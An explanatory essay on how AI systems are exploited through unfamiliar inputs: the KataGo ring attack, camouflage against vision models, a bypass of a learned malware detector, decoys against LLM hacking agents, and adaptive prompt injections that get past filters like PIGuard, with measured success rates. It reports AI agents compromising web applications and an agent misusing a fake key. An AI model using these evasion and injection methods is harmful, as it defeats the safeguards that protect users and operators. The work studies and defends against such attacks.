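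In the nine rounds, training adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a faster way of generating varied attacks might eventually let a program train against enough of them. A human who knows about the trap can easily defend against it by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger.

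### Too little variety in self-play

Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is the more likely cause. If both copies of a program wrongly evaluate rings as safe, neither tends to attack them, so their games contain almost no examples that would correct the mistake. DeepMind's league for StarCraft II dealt with this problem by training exploiters, and Tseng and colleagues mention such populations of agents as a possible remedy for Go.

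Work by a separate team at DeepMind provides some support. Its attacker, trained against a replica of AlphaZero, won 90 per cent of games when the replica didn't search and 65 per cent when the replica used 800 visits.

But the weakness may not depend on self-play. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Using 24 games from the original ring attack, they estimated that it had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding against the convolutional network and a 24 per cent chance against the mixed one.

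The convolutional network was vulnerable even though it hadn't learned from self-play, presumably because human players seldom build large rings either. This suggests that the underlying problem is a lack of relevant training examples, and that self-play is one way this lack can arise. The mixed network's result suggests that architecture matters after all, but it comes from a weaker test than the one the transformer failed, because nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed network.

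It is hard to supply enough variety in training positions by hand. Wu noted in 2023 that there are many tactically distinct kinds of ring fight, and that KataGo was learning some much faster than others. Rings differ in size, in how many liberties each side has, and in whether the group inside is alive. A person who understands what a ring is can handle all of these, but the successive attacks show that KataGo's training on some kinds didn't carry over reliably to the rest.

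### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of the ring or gift attacks on KataGo's networks of 2025 or 2026, so we don't know whether the attacks still work. KataGo has had more time to train on the positions Wu added, and by the summer of 2026 it supported transformer networks, which its developers describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. Neither change shows that the attacks would now fail, since new adversaries beat the earlier repairs.

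In ordinary play, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, faced KataGo in three games in Seoul in July 2026, with a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points at the start. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4½ points on 19 July. He won the third by 11½ points two days later, according to 강 (2026) in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Reports of the match don't describe a ring attack or anything similar.

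In the second game Shin chose an opening that KataGo had been specifically trained on, Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, which is a long and extremely complicated sequence. Go programs used to make serious mistakes in it, but Wu had dealt with that years earlier by adding a large collection of its variations to KataGo's training. Shin started the game ahead, and he wanted the sequence because it settles a large part of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. He said afterwards that the plan had worked, but that for a while in the middle of the game he had thought he was losing.

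Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers gave Shin the handicap and extra time because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. Shin's win with those advantages is impressive, but it doesn't contradict this.

### The argument over the word "superhuman"

The February 2023 post argued that the best programs probably aren't superhuman if a strong amateur can beat them consistently. It originally said that Go was no longer "solved", but the wording was changed after readers pointed out that a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known.

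One critic replied that Pelrine had merely carried out a strategy that a computer had found through an extensive search. The author compared this to ordinary chess preparation, saying that a win over Magnus Carlsen with an engine's idea would still count. The critic called this fair, but thought it would be less clear whose win it was if the challenger had first queried a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times. The author answered that it would probably take a grandmaster to exploit any flaw found that way, whereas KataGo lost to a way of playing that novices could beat.

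The comparison with preparation seems fair with respect to the result. Pelrine had no moves to memorise and had to apply the idea himself in positions he had never seen. The access was unusual, but Kramnik also practised for months on a copy of Deep Fritz, and nobody credited his wins in Bahrain to that.

Other objections were factual. The same critic suggested that only KataGo had the problem, but withdrew the claim after a member of Wang's team described the games against Leela Zero and ELF. Another reader asked whether Pelrine had faced a weakened KataGo, since he played it at 100,000 visits rather than ten million. The reply was that 100,000 is still hundreds of times more than KataGo needs to outplay any human who doesn't know about the trap.

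Much of the disagreement comes from using "superhuman" in two senses. It can mean that a program beats the best players when they try to win by playing good Go, which is true of KataGo, or that no human can beat it, which was not. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard close to the second sense. A program is not "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill would reliably and knowingly do much better when given its decisions by an observer who knows exactly when it is about to go wrong. None of the programs they tested, up to KataGo's network of May 2024, met this standard, because an amateur would have saved the ring. Gleave and colleagues see this as a warning to anyone who plans to use one AI system to supervise another.

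In 2023 an amateur who knew about the ring beat a version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone handicap, but in 2026 the best player in the world needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo by playing good Go.

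## Unfamiliar inputs and settings in military and computer security

KataGo's opponents could produce a ring of stones only through legal moves, but someone trying to get past a camera or a malware scanner can give it almost any input, and its developers can't test every possibility beforehand. Defenders of a computer network have a similar freedom, because they decide much of what an intruder finds there.

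### Hiding from machine recognition

In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test of a robot that the US military research agency DARPA was developing to detect approaching people. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged them to touch the robot without being detected. As Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it, the robot detected none of the eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

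The system's training data showed people walking, so somersaults and boxes were out of distribution. A human sentry would have spotted the box at once, especially as the Marines inside were giggling. The disguise worked against this system but would have been a poor choice against most other observers, just as the Go strategy that beats KataGo loses to amateurs.

The story is an anecdote that Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre, rather than a published experiment. Six days of data from one squad is also very little. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test didn't show what the systems of 2023 could do.

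The tyres on Russian bombers are better documented, but their purpose is less certain. Satellite images from August 2023 show a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage, and later images show other types of aircraft covered in the same way. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that the tyres might break up the aircraft's infrared outline and confuse cruise missiles that compare the picture from their sensor with a library of stored targets. Ukraine had recently received missiles with infrared imaging sensors. Other observers thought the tyres might give some physical protection against drones.

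At a public discussion in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on a plane's wings make it hard for "a lot of computer-vision models" to recognise the plane (CSIS transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*). The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) read too much into this remark by treating it as official confirmation of why Russia put tyres on its aircraft. Moore was talking about software for searching images, and she didn't mention missiles or Russia in that passage, as Business Insider also pointed out. Her remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse some recognition software, but it doesn't establish why Russia used them or whether a missile ever missed because of them.

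Moore was more concerned with how long it takes to respond. If retraining a model takes six months, the other side can replace the tyres with something else the next day, and the model fails again. If an army changes its disguise every 30 days and the developers need 7 days to retrain their model, each disguise works for about 23 per cent of the time it is in use. If they need six months, every disguise works until the army abandons it.

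Developers can sometimes prepare without access to the real target. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Ukraine trained algorithms on pictures of Russian aircraft types in Ukrainian museums for part of its June 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases. Those pictures would not show aircraft with tyres on them unless someone had put tyres on the museum aircraft.

### Misleading a learned malware detector

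Traditional antivirus software compares each file with stored signatures of known malware, so a small change to a file can prevent a match. A learned detector is meant to recognise malware that nobody has catalogued. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports how the security company Cylance described the process. A parser extracts features, which can be anything measurable about the file, and an algorithm then scores them. Developers train the algorithm on files they already know to be malicious or harmless, and a new malicious file scores badly if its features resemble those of earlier malware.

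A file's author can change many of its features without changing what the file does when it runs. A very simple detector might add up points for a file's features and block any file with a total above zero. If a malicious file scores +6 for the way it is built, its author can add text that scores −8 because it is associated with harmless programs. The total falls to −2, and the detector lets the file through.

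In July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber reported a weakness of this kind in Cylance's antivirus product, whose neural network was biased towards rating files as safe if they contained text associated with a particular video game. Adding such text to malware made the product classify most of it as harmless. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85 per cent. Skylight's own account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, gives close to 90 per cent of 384 malicious files. Cylance objected to the term "universal bypass" because the method got past only one of the product's anti-malware components. It reported a success rate of 50 per cent in its internal tests, though even at that rate an attacker would need very few attempts.

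Cylance issued a fix within three days of the disclosure. It added tampering checks to the parser, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In the simple detector, limiting the points for harmless-looking text to −3 would bring the malicious file's total back to +3, and the detector would block it.

CERT expected the fix to block the text Skylight had used and to make similar tricks harder to find. But it thought attackers could almost certainly still use the remaining features to evade detection, and it advised customers to keep other kinds of protection, such as signatures and network monitoring. An attacker then has to evade several systems that judge a file in different ways.

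### Decoys for automated attackers

Defenders can also steer the contest. A honeypot is a fake system or page with no legitimate use, so anyone who visits it is suspect. A fake password or key works similarly, because only someone who has been snooping would try to use it. Defenders set such traps for human intruders long before they faced language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses a command, reads the result, then chooses the next one. An agent has to rely on what the network returns, and the defender partly controls that.

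*Perry* (2025) describes an early experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the attacker. Without decoys, the agent stole data in two of ten trials. With decoys, it failed in all thirty trials, ten for each of three arrangements. If decoys made no difference, both successes would fall among the ten trials without decoys about 6 per cent of the time, so the theft result is only suggestive. The agent's commands are better evidence, since around 90 per cent of them went to decoys.

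Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested a more elaborate defence on web applications with known security flaws. It works in three stages:

1. Before any attack, one AI agent reads the application's code and predicts up to ten places that an attacker might target. A second agent designs fake pages and credentials to go with them.
2. During the attack, a router running ordinary fixed code watches each visitor. It confirms a visitor as an attacker if they touch a decoy or send something that looks like an attack to one of the predicted places.
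3. From then on, the router sends everything from that visitor to an isolated copy of the application containing a fake secret.

The researchers used the model Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX as attackers. ARTEX is an open-source attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. Neither attacker was told which flaw an application had.

| Attacker and tasks | Real system compromised without the defence | Real system compromised with it | Attack worked on the copy |
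|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The last column shows that the decoys didn't make ARTEX much worse at breaking into applications. It often found a working attack but used it on the wrong machine. A chess player who avoids positions the opponent has prepared hopes for weaker replies, but this defence can work even if the attacker performs as well as ever.

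The router had to act before the attack reached the real system, and it usually did. On the first 40 tasks, it confirmed ARTEX as an attacker after a median of six requests, or about 27 seconds. The planning agent named the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans. When the agent missed it, the router still caught ARTEX because ARTEX tried other places first, so an attacker that went straight to the flaw might have got through.

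ARTEX also told its user that a planted secret was genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs with decoys. In five of those 30 runs, its report correctly identified another item as a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

These are large effects, but Roh and colleagues ran each task only once per arrangement. They also didn't test the obvious alternative of blocking a visitor once the router had confirmed an attack. In their tests, the router didn't have to identify which requests came from the same attacker. It would have to on the open internet, where an attacker can return under a new address.

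In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small language model tried to export protected records from a test system in 60 sessions. It succeeded in all 20 sessions where a debugging page exposed a real key. It failed in all 20 where Ghifiardi had removed the page, and in all 20 where the page held a fake key instead. The fake key prevented no more exports than removing the page did, but it let the system identify the attacker and cut it off in 19 of the 20 sessions.

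The two experiments are compatible because a decoy is more useful when the defender doesn't yet know what to repair. Ghifiardi knew where the vulnerability was and could fix it, whereas the defence in the other experiment had to protect applications whose flaws the planning agents had not been told about.

A decoy's position also matters. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi had placed decoys beside the exposed key, and a different model ignored them, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. An attacker with a good route to its goal has no reason to explore. In another trial, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key picked up the fake one, used it and lost its access. Honest users are supposed to leave decoys alone, but an AI agent working for an honest user may not. All of this evidence comes from one researcher, who tested one artificial target with models far smaller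 than the leading ones.

Decoys that a defender sets up in advance have the same drawback as an opening file. *AgentSnare* (2026) argues that they become less effective as an agent explores, and describes a system that creates new ones during the attack. Roh and colleagues report that AgentSnare prevented every real break-in on 15 tasks, with three attempts at each. In their own experiment, adding new decoys during the attack, together with stricter routing rules, brought no statistically significant improvement, but the fixed plan had already stopped ARTEX every time, so there was little left to improve.

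Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an attacking agent called Rouxii identified common honeypots 97 per cent of the time when its instructions listed what to look for, and 19 per cent of the time without the list. A defence that works because few attackers expect it should therefore become less effective as it spreads, much like a surprise in the opening.

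### Networks that keep changing

Another approach is to keep changing the network, for example its addresses or the routes data takes. Security researchers call this moving-target defence. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) explains that each change makes some of the attacker's knowledge out of date, but frequent changes use resources and can make the service worse for legitimate users.

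In *MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026), frequent random route changes reduced the success rate of several multi-stage attacks to between 4 and 20 per cent. The attacks took 160 to 311 seconds to complete. These results come from small test networks and provide little evidence of how a language-model agent would cope.

Speed should matter a great deal. Suppose that a network changes at random, once a minute on average, and that an attack fails if the network changes before it is finished. An attack that takes *t* seconds then succeeds with probability

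e^(−*t*/60).

That is about 14 per cent for an attack that takes two minutes and 72 per cent for one that takes 20 seconds. A defender facing the faster attacker would have to change the network six times as often to get the same protection, and the extra changes would burden legitimate users.

### Familiar attacks and newly found flaws

In real attacks, AI has so far mainly made attackers faster. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind, and judged that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all of them. Most of these attackers evidently didn't need methods unfamiliar to defenders, because so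 many systems lacked basic protection.

Meanwhile, AI is finding many previously unknown flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws recorded that year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but says that attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws. These figures don't contradict the British finding, because a familiar type of attack can exploit a newly discovered flaw.

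An obscure flaw in a little-used program used to be fairly safe because few people had time to look for it. AI tools weaken that protection by making the search easier, so safety depends more on how quickly someone repairs a flaw after it is found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 AI-found flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list and another 4,866 that had been reported to the software's maintainers.

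### Why it helps to move last

Once a company releases a security filter, the filter stays the same until the next update. In the meantime, attackers can test it and choose what to send. The table gives invented success rates for two attacks against two detectors.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0% | 40% |
| Detector B | 40% | 0% |

If the defender installs either detector and the attacker can find out which, the attacker succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If the defender sees the attack first, the attacker never succeeds. If neither knows the other's choice, both do best by choosing at random, and the attacker succeeds 20 per cent of the time. More generally, if *s*(*d*, *a*) is the success rate of attack *a* against detector *d*, then

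min over *d* of max over *a* of *s*(*d*, *a*) ≥ max over *a* of min over *d* of *s*(*d*, *a*).

The left side is the attacker's success rate when the defender commits first, and it can never be lower than the right side, which is the rate when the attacker commits first.

A test with a fixed list of attacks is easier for the defender, since developers can build a detector with that list in mind. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes for prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a hotel review, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for.

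Their attacker starts by trying known injections on the protected agent. It sees only how many succeed across a set of user requests, not the defence or the agent's internals. A language model uses these results to generate possible reasons why some attempts failed, then writes a new injection. After six rounds, the attacker keeps the most successful injection. The table shows how often injections succeeded against agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

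| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Mainly limits what the agent may do | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard's perfect score against the fixed attack was therefore a poor guide to how exploitable it was, just as poker programs' results against each other were a poor guide to how exploitable they were. A determined attacker could also easily use more than six rounds.

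The attack's success also depends on the underlying model. GPT-4o-mini is old and easy to mislead. With the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adapted attack against PIGuard succeeded only 4.6 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the fixed injections only 0.3 per cent of the time even with no defence installed, so a filter tested on it could seem to work while doing nothing.

### Training a model against an attacker that adapts

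OpenAI has tried to let an attacker adapt to a model before its release instead of afterwards. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI attacker that trained against several defending models while they trained against it. The attacker earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted it and finished the user's task. The attacker could test drafts of an attack on the defender and revise them before submitting it.

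In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. Training it against a varied group of defenders encouraged it to search for each model's particular weaknesses, much as DeepMind's league did for its StarCraft II agents. The training used about as much computing as OpenAI's main reinforcement-learning runs for its recent GPT-5 models.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test whether the resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks, the researchers trained the model on the weaker half of one set and tested it on the stronger half. They also left some types of task, including all agentic coding, out of its injection training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of the attacks in these tests, though grading errors made a perfect score impossible. When GPT-Red attacked it directly in scenarios from a public contest,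 fewer than 4 per cent of attempts succeeded. Resistance to injections that imitate a model's own reasoning rose from 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 per cent for GPT-5.6.

This is more than memorising a list of known attacks. GPT-Red could revise its attacks on GPT-5.6, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In Go, adversarial training stopped the attacks KataGo had seen, but adversaries trained afterwards found new ones. The equivalent test would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it. Wallace and colleagues plan to keep training both sides and consider robustness "far from solved". They add that GPT-Red has had less training with images and long conversations, and that human testers may think of types of attack it never tried.

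### Detecting bad input or limiting what a system may do

A filter such as PIGuard depends on its training to recognise injections, so attackers can look for wording that the training did not cover. Other defences restrict the agent's actions regardless of the text it reads, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording an injection that asks for a forbidden action. Progent limits the tools an agent can use to those the user's request seems to need. ROPE checks where information came from, and normally allows a sensitive detail, such as the account that will receive a payment, only if it can be traced back to the user.

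The difference is clearest when the user leaves a lot to the agent. Ma and colleagues separated fully specified requests, such as changing an address to one the user provides, from open-ended ones, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adapted injections succeeded in 17.3 per cent of the fully specified requests and 54.2 per cent of the open-ended ones. An injection in a to-do list can look like another task, so a filter has little to detect. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the success rate stayed at or below 11 per cent for every kind of request.

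Part of that protection comes from stopping the agent from doing its work. For many open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT allow the agent only to read, so nobody can trick it into making a payment, but it can't pay the user's bills either. DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2 to 45.6 per cent. CaMeL, which also tracks where information comes from, was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced useful work the most on four of the five models. The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the number of completed tasks, by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed.

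Progent and ROPE reduce performance by at most seven percentage points, which makes them look like the best compromise. Some of the researchers who ran the test also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. Restrictions also depend on someone writing the right rules, because an attacker can do harm while staying within a rule that is too permissive.

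## Lawyers against opponents who use predictive software

A lawyer has less room for surprise than a hacker or a chess player, because court rules require each side to disclose most of its claims, evidence and arguments in advance. But lawyers do prepare with software, and an opponent could in principle steer a case towards questions that the software handles badly. Nobody appears to have published an example of a lawyer doing this deliberately. Most of the evidence concerns how well the software predicts cases and how much surprise the rules allow, and much of it comes from the United States.

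### What the software covers

The simplest litigation software compiles statistics from court records, such as how often a judge grants motions to dismiss, how long cases take in each court, and how a law firm's earlier cases ended. Other programs estimate how likely a case is to end in a win, a loss or a settlement. Review software sorts the documents each side must hand over before trial.

Language models are a more recent addition to these tools. A lawyer can give a model the other side's brief and ask for its weak points, or submit a draft and ask how the opponent will probably reply. In May 2025, National Law Review's *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* noted that lawyers and vendors were claiming almost daily that language models could replace older review software, or soon would. It also warned of lawyers who had relied on the models and cited cases that did not exist.

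The statistics have large gaps because many settlements are confidential and the US federal courts charge for documents through their online system, PACER. *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism* (Engstrom and Gelbach, 2020) calculates that a litigant who needed three documents from each of 20,000 cases, at $1.50 each, would pay $90,000 to make predictions for a single lawsuit. It cites an estimate of about $1 billion for the whole PACER collection.

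A language model can analyse an argument that appears in no database, and lawyers can usually consult one throughout a case. This makes a lawsuit closer to correspondence chess, where engines are often allowed during play, than to a title match, where they are banned.

### How well programs predict cases

According to Legal Futures' *The robot judge*, in 2004 a statistical model correctly predicted 75 per cent of US Supreme Court outcomes, while leading academics predicted 59 per cent. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman extended this kind of prediction from a single term to almost two centuries of decisions in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016). Their program predicted about 70 per cent of outcomes correctly, using only information available before each decision, including where the case came from and how the justices had voted in the past.

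Legal Futures also describes a program that read text from the published judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and was 79 per cent accurate on the court's cases. Judges write these judgments after reaching a decision, so their account of the facts may already lean towards the result.

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling studied the same court in *Using Machine Learning to Predict Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2020). Their program averaged 75 per cent accuracy across nine articles of the human rights convention, where guessing would have given about 50. When it predicted later cases from earlier ones, the average fell to between 58 and 68 per cent, presumably because the disputes and the court's approach to them had changed. A version given only the judges' surnames reached 65 per cent. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, later reduced the problem of hindsight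 by predicting from documents the court publishes early in a case, often years before its decision.

In the most useful recent test, *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. They trained a program on the earliest 80 per cent and tested it on the rest. At each new filing, the program used only the record so far to estimate the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The outcome it rated most likely was correct 61 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for always guessing a settlement.

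The outcomes of the most similar earlier cases were the program's strongest predictor. Information about the judge and the law firms added little once it had the rest of the record. When the program gave a win or a loss more than a 90 per cent chance, it was right at least 95 per cent of the time, but it was that confident about only one filing in twenty. Disputes involving companies, intellectual property or real estate were among the hardest to predict. Companies are among the litigants best able to pay for such software, but it can't reliably predict many of their cases, even when no one has steered them away from what it can analyse.

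*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested whether language models could work out which version of a statute governed a case. The models scored over 70 per cent when the newer version applied and below 25 per cent when the older one did. They could often state the relevant law when asked about it directly, but failed to apply it to the facts.

People can also easily overestimate how well a language model forecasts, because it may have information from after the date of the forecast. *TEMPO* (2026) describes a model that had to predict the outcome of a Social Security case as of 4 June 2018. Its evidence included two supposed rulings against the claimant, one dated later that June and the other in August, although she won.

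### How the rules limit surprise

A surprising legal argument has to persuade a judge, whereas a surprising chess move needs nobody's approval. An argument that is new to the opponent's software is usually new to the judge too, who will want to know why no court has accepted it before. The judge must also follow binding precedent from higher courts.

The opponent normally gets time to reply too. In US federal courts, a defendant usually has 21 days to answer a complaint. The answer must state defences such as an expired time limit, or the defendant may lose them. Both sides must disclose the witnesses and documents they may use to support their case, and expert reports are generally due at least 90 days before trial. Judges can exclude evidence that a party wrongly held back. They also commonly disregard arguments first raised in the last brief on a motion, and appeal courts usually refuse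 to hear arguments not raised at trial.

A lawyer who notices that the other side's software has missed a binding decision directly supporting that side can almost never exploit the omission, because the duty of candour in American professional rules requires the lawyer to tell the court about the decision. Every legal claim a lawyer files must also have a serious basis in existing law or a serious argument for changing it.

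Appeal judges decide questions of law afresh, so they can reverse a ruling that a party won only because its surprised opponent answered badly.

Lawyers have more room for surprise in the courtroom itself. The federal disclosure rules exempt evidence that a party will use only to challenge a witness's credibility, and a witness under cross-examination can't ask a language model for help. The surprise therefore affects an unaided person, and lawyers used this tactic long before they had predictive software.

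A lawyer also has trouble finding out what the opponent's software covers. Anyone can subscribe to the same commercial product, but the work-product doctrine generally protects a lawyer's preparation from the other side. Engstrom and Gelbach expect disputes over whether the doctrine should protect a program's output in the same way.

### Choosing another court

Lawyers have long chosen courts they expect to favour their clients, and American judges mostly accept this. Engstrom and Gelbach note that vendors already market software to help lawyers do this. It is only conjecture that lawyers might choose a court because the opponent's software has little data on it.

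The two researchers doubt that such software works well even for its buyers, because litigants change their behaviour in response to its predictions. In their example, judges dismiss 60 per cent of injury claims and similar cases in one court and 20 per cent in another. Defendants who learn this try to move every case to the first court. But the gap may exist because plaintiffs in the second court bring stronger claims. If so, the first court's judges might also dismiss only 20 per cent of the transferred cases, and the defendants who moved would gain nothing. If each court had started with 100 cases and all of the second court's cases moved, the first court's dismissal rate would then fall to 40 per cent.

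Results from Lera and colleagues suggest that a plaintiff would do little to escape prediction by choosing a court with few digital records. When they left out the text of the filings, the similar cases and all information about judges and firms, the accuracy of their predictions fell only from 61 to 58 per cent. They also found state cases more predictable than federal ones, probably because state courts handle so many routine claims. A plaintiff who chose a court with few records would lose the same records as the opponent and might have to give up a more favourable court.

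### An unusual legal theory

Lawyers often put forward new legal theories, usually because the familiar ones don't fit the facts. The idea that they would do so to evade an opponent's predictive software is also conjecture. A new theory might make a forecast based on similar earlier cases less reliable, because there would be few such cases. But the lawyer would also have few precedents to cite.

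An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the pay-off condition. A company suing a former supplier has a 50 per cent chance of winning with a familiar contract argument. An unusual theory would give it a 38 per cent chance against a well-prepared reply, a drop *c* of 12 percentage points. If the supplier's lawyers are unprepared, the unusual theory's chance rises by *L*, which is 15 points. The unusual theory is therefore the better choice only if the probability *p* that they are unprepared is above 12/15, or 80 per cent.

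On the day the complaint arrives, *p* may be 90 per cent. Three weeks later, after the supplier's lawyers have researched the theory and tested replies with a language model, it may be 10 per cent. The company's chance of winning is then 38 + 0.1 × 15 = 39.5 per cent, below the 50 per cent it started with.

The company could save the theory for a hearing, where *p* would still be 90 per cent and its chance of winning would be 51.5 per cent. But if the judge gives the supplier time to reply on half of such occasions, the company's average chance falls to 45.5 per cent. Court rules let a plaintiff plead both theories, which greatly reduces the disadvantage of using the second. It is then worth adding if a judge might accept it, whether or not it surprises anyone.

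Language models' trouble with older statutes looks more promising, because the lawyer gives up nothing by relying on the correct law. If a case falls under an older version of a statute, the opponent's model might apply the new one. However, the lawyer has to cite the older version to win, and the brief would then give the model a hint about the timing of the law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* found that simple hints of this kind substantially improved the models' answers.

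### Changing the order of motions and offers

Varying the timing of motions and settlement offers is an ordinary tactic, but there is no documented case of lawyers using it to mislead an opponent's software. Procedural rules also fix part of the order in which lawyers must raise issues. In federal court, for instance, a defendant who files a motion to dismiss without objecting to the court's power over them normally loses that objection.

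An unusually early or late offer would help if the software were much less certain at that stage. Lera and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy,

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where the *p*ᵢ are the probabilities of the three outcomes. This is zero when one outcome is certain and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely. Among cases of the same length, average entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 from the first filings to the last. That is slightly more uncertain than a forecast of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. New filings didn't make the forecasts sharper on average, so a litigant has no obvious moment at which the program is unusually weak.

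Better predictions could still change who gets a settlement offer. Engstrom and Gelbach explain that a defendant who faces many similar suits and can't tell strong claims from weak ones has to settle them all on much the same terms. With good predictions, the defendant can settle the strong claims and fight the weak ones. A plaintiff with a weak claim would therefore like the predictions to stay uncertain, but can't do much beyond keeping private whatever the disclosure rules allow.

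### Documents unlike the review sample

In technology-assisted review, lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from these labels to sort the rest. The side handing over documents usually runs this software, so it has the best opportunity to misuse it. Engstrom and Gelbach warn that a well-funded party could build the training sample so that the program misses especially damaging documents. The other side would find this hard to detect.

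The usual checks can miss a small group of unusual documents. In a hypothetical case, a program finds 36,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000 others. Lawyers check a random 1,500 of the discarded documents and find that 15, or 1 per cent, are relevant. They estimate that the program missed about 9,000 relevant documents and found 80 per cent of the total, which may satisfy both sides. But if the discarded documents include 50 damaging emails in which employees used code words, the chance that the lawyers' sample contains even one of them is only about 8 per cent.

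*Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) concludes that review software can be abused but that proper review processes can prevent this. It recommends better measures of review quality. In the example, lawyers could search separately for the code words or check the messages of the employees most involved.

A party might also hand over documents in a form that confuses the software the other side uses to read them. An older version of this tactic is to bury an opponent in irrelevant documents, which *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech* lists among lawyers' established tricks, along with delaying interviews of witnesses and reading requests in an absurdly technical way. Researchers have warned that lawyers could aim such tricks at a program's blind spots, but this is not yet a documented practice. Federal rules require parties to produce electronic files in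 the form in which they normally keep them or in another reasonably usable form, and a lawyer who disguises evidence risks court penalties.

### France's ban on profiling judges

A legislature can ban some of the software's analysis for everyone, much as Chess960 removes both players' opening preparation. In 2019 France prohibited anyone from reusing the identities of judges, prosecutors and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their jobs. *Amendement n° 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018) proposed the wording and set out penalties of up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Decisions stay public, normally with the judges' names, and the ban still allows people to predict cases without using those names.

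Terlier and colleagues wanted to prevent rankings that label one judge harsher than another, or more likely to side with women than with men. Deputies who challenged the ban on profiling judges argued that knowing more about how judges decide would make litigants more equal. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban in March 2019, reasoning that profiles could lead to pressure on judges and to strategic choices of court that would damage the justice system.

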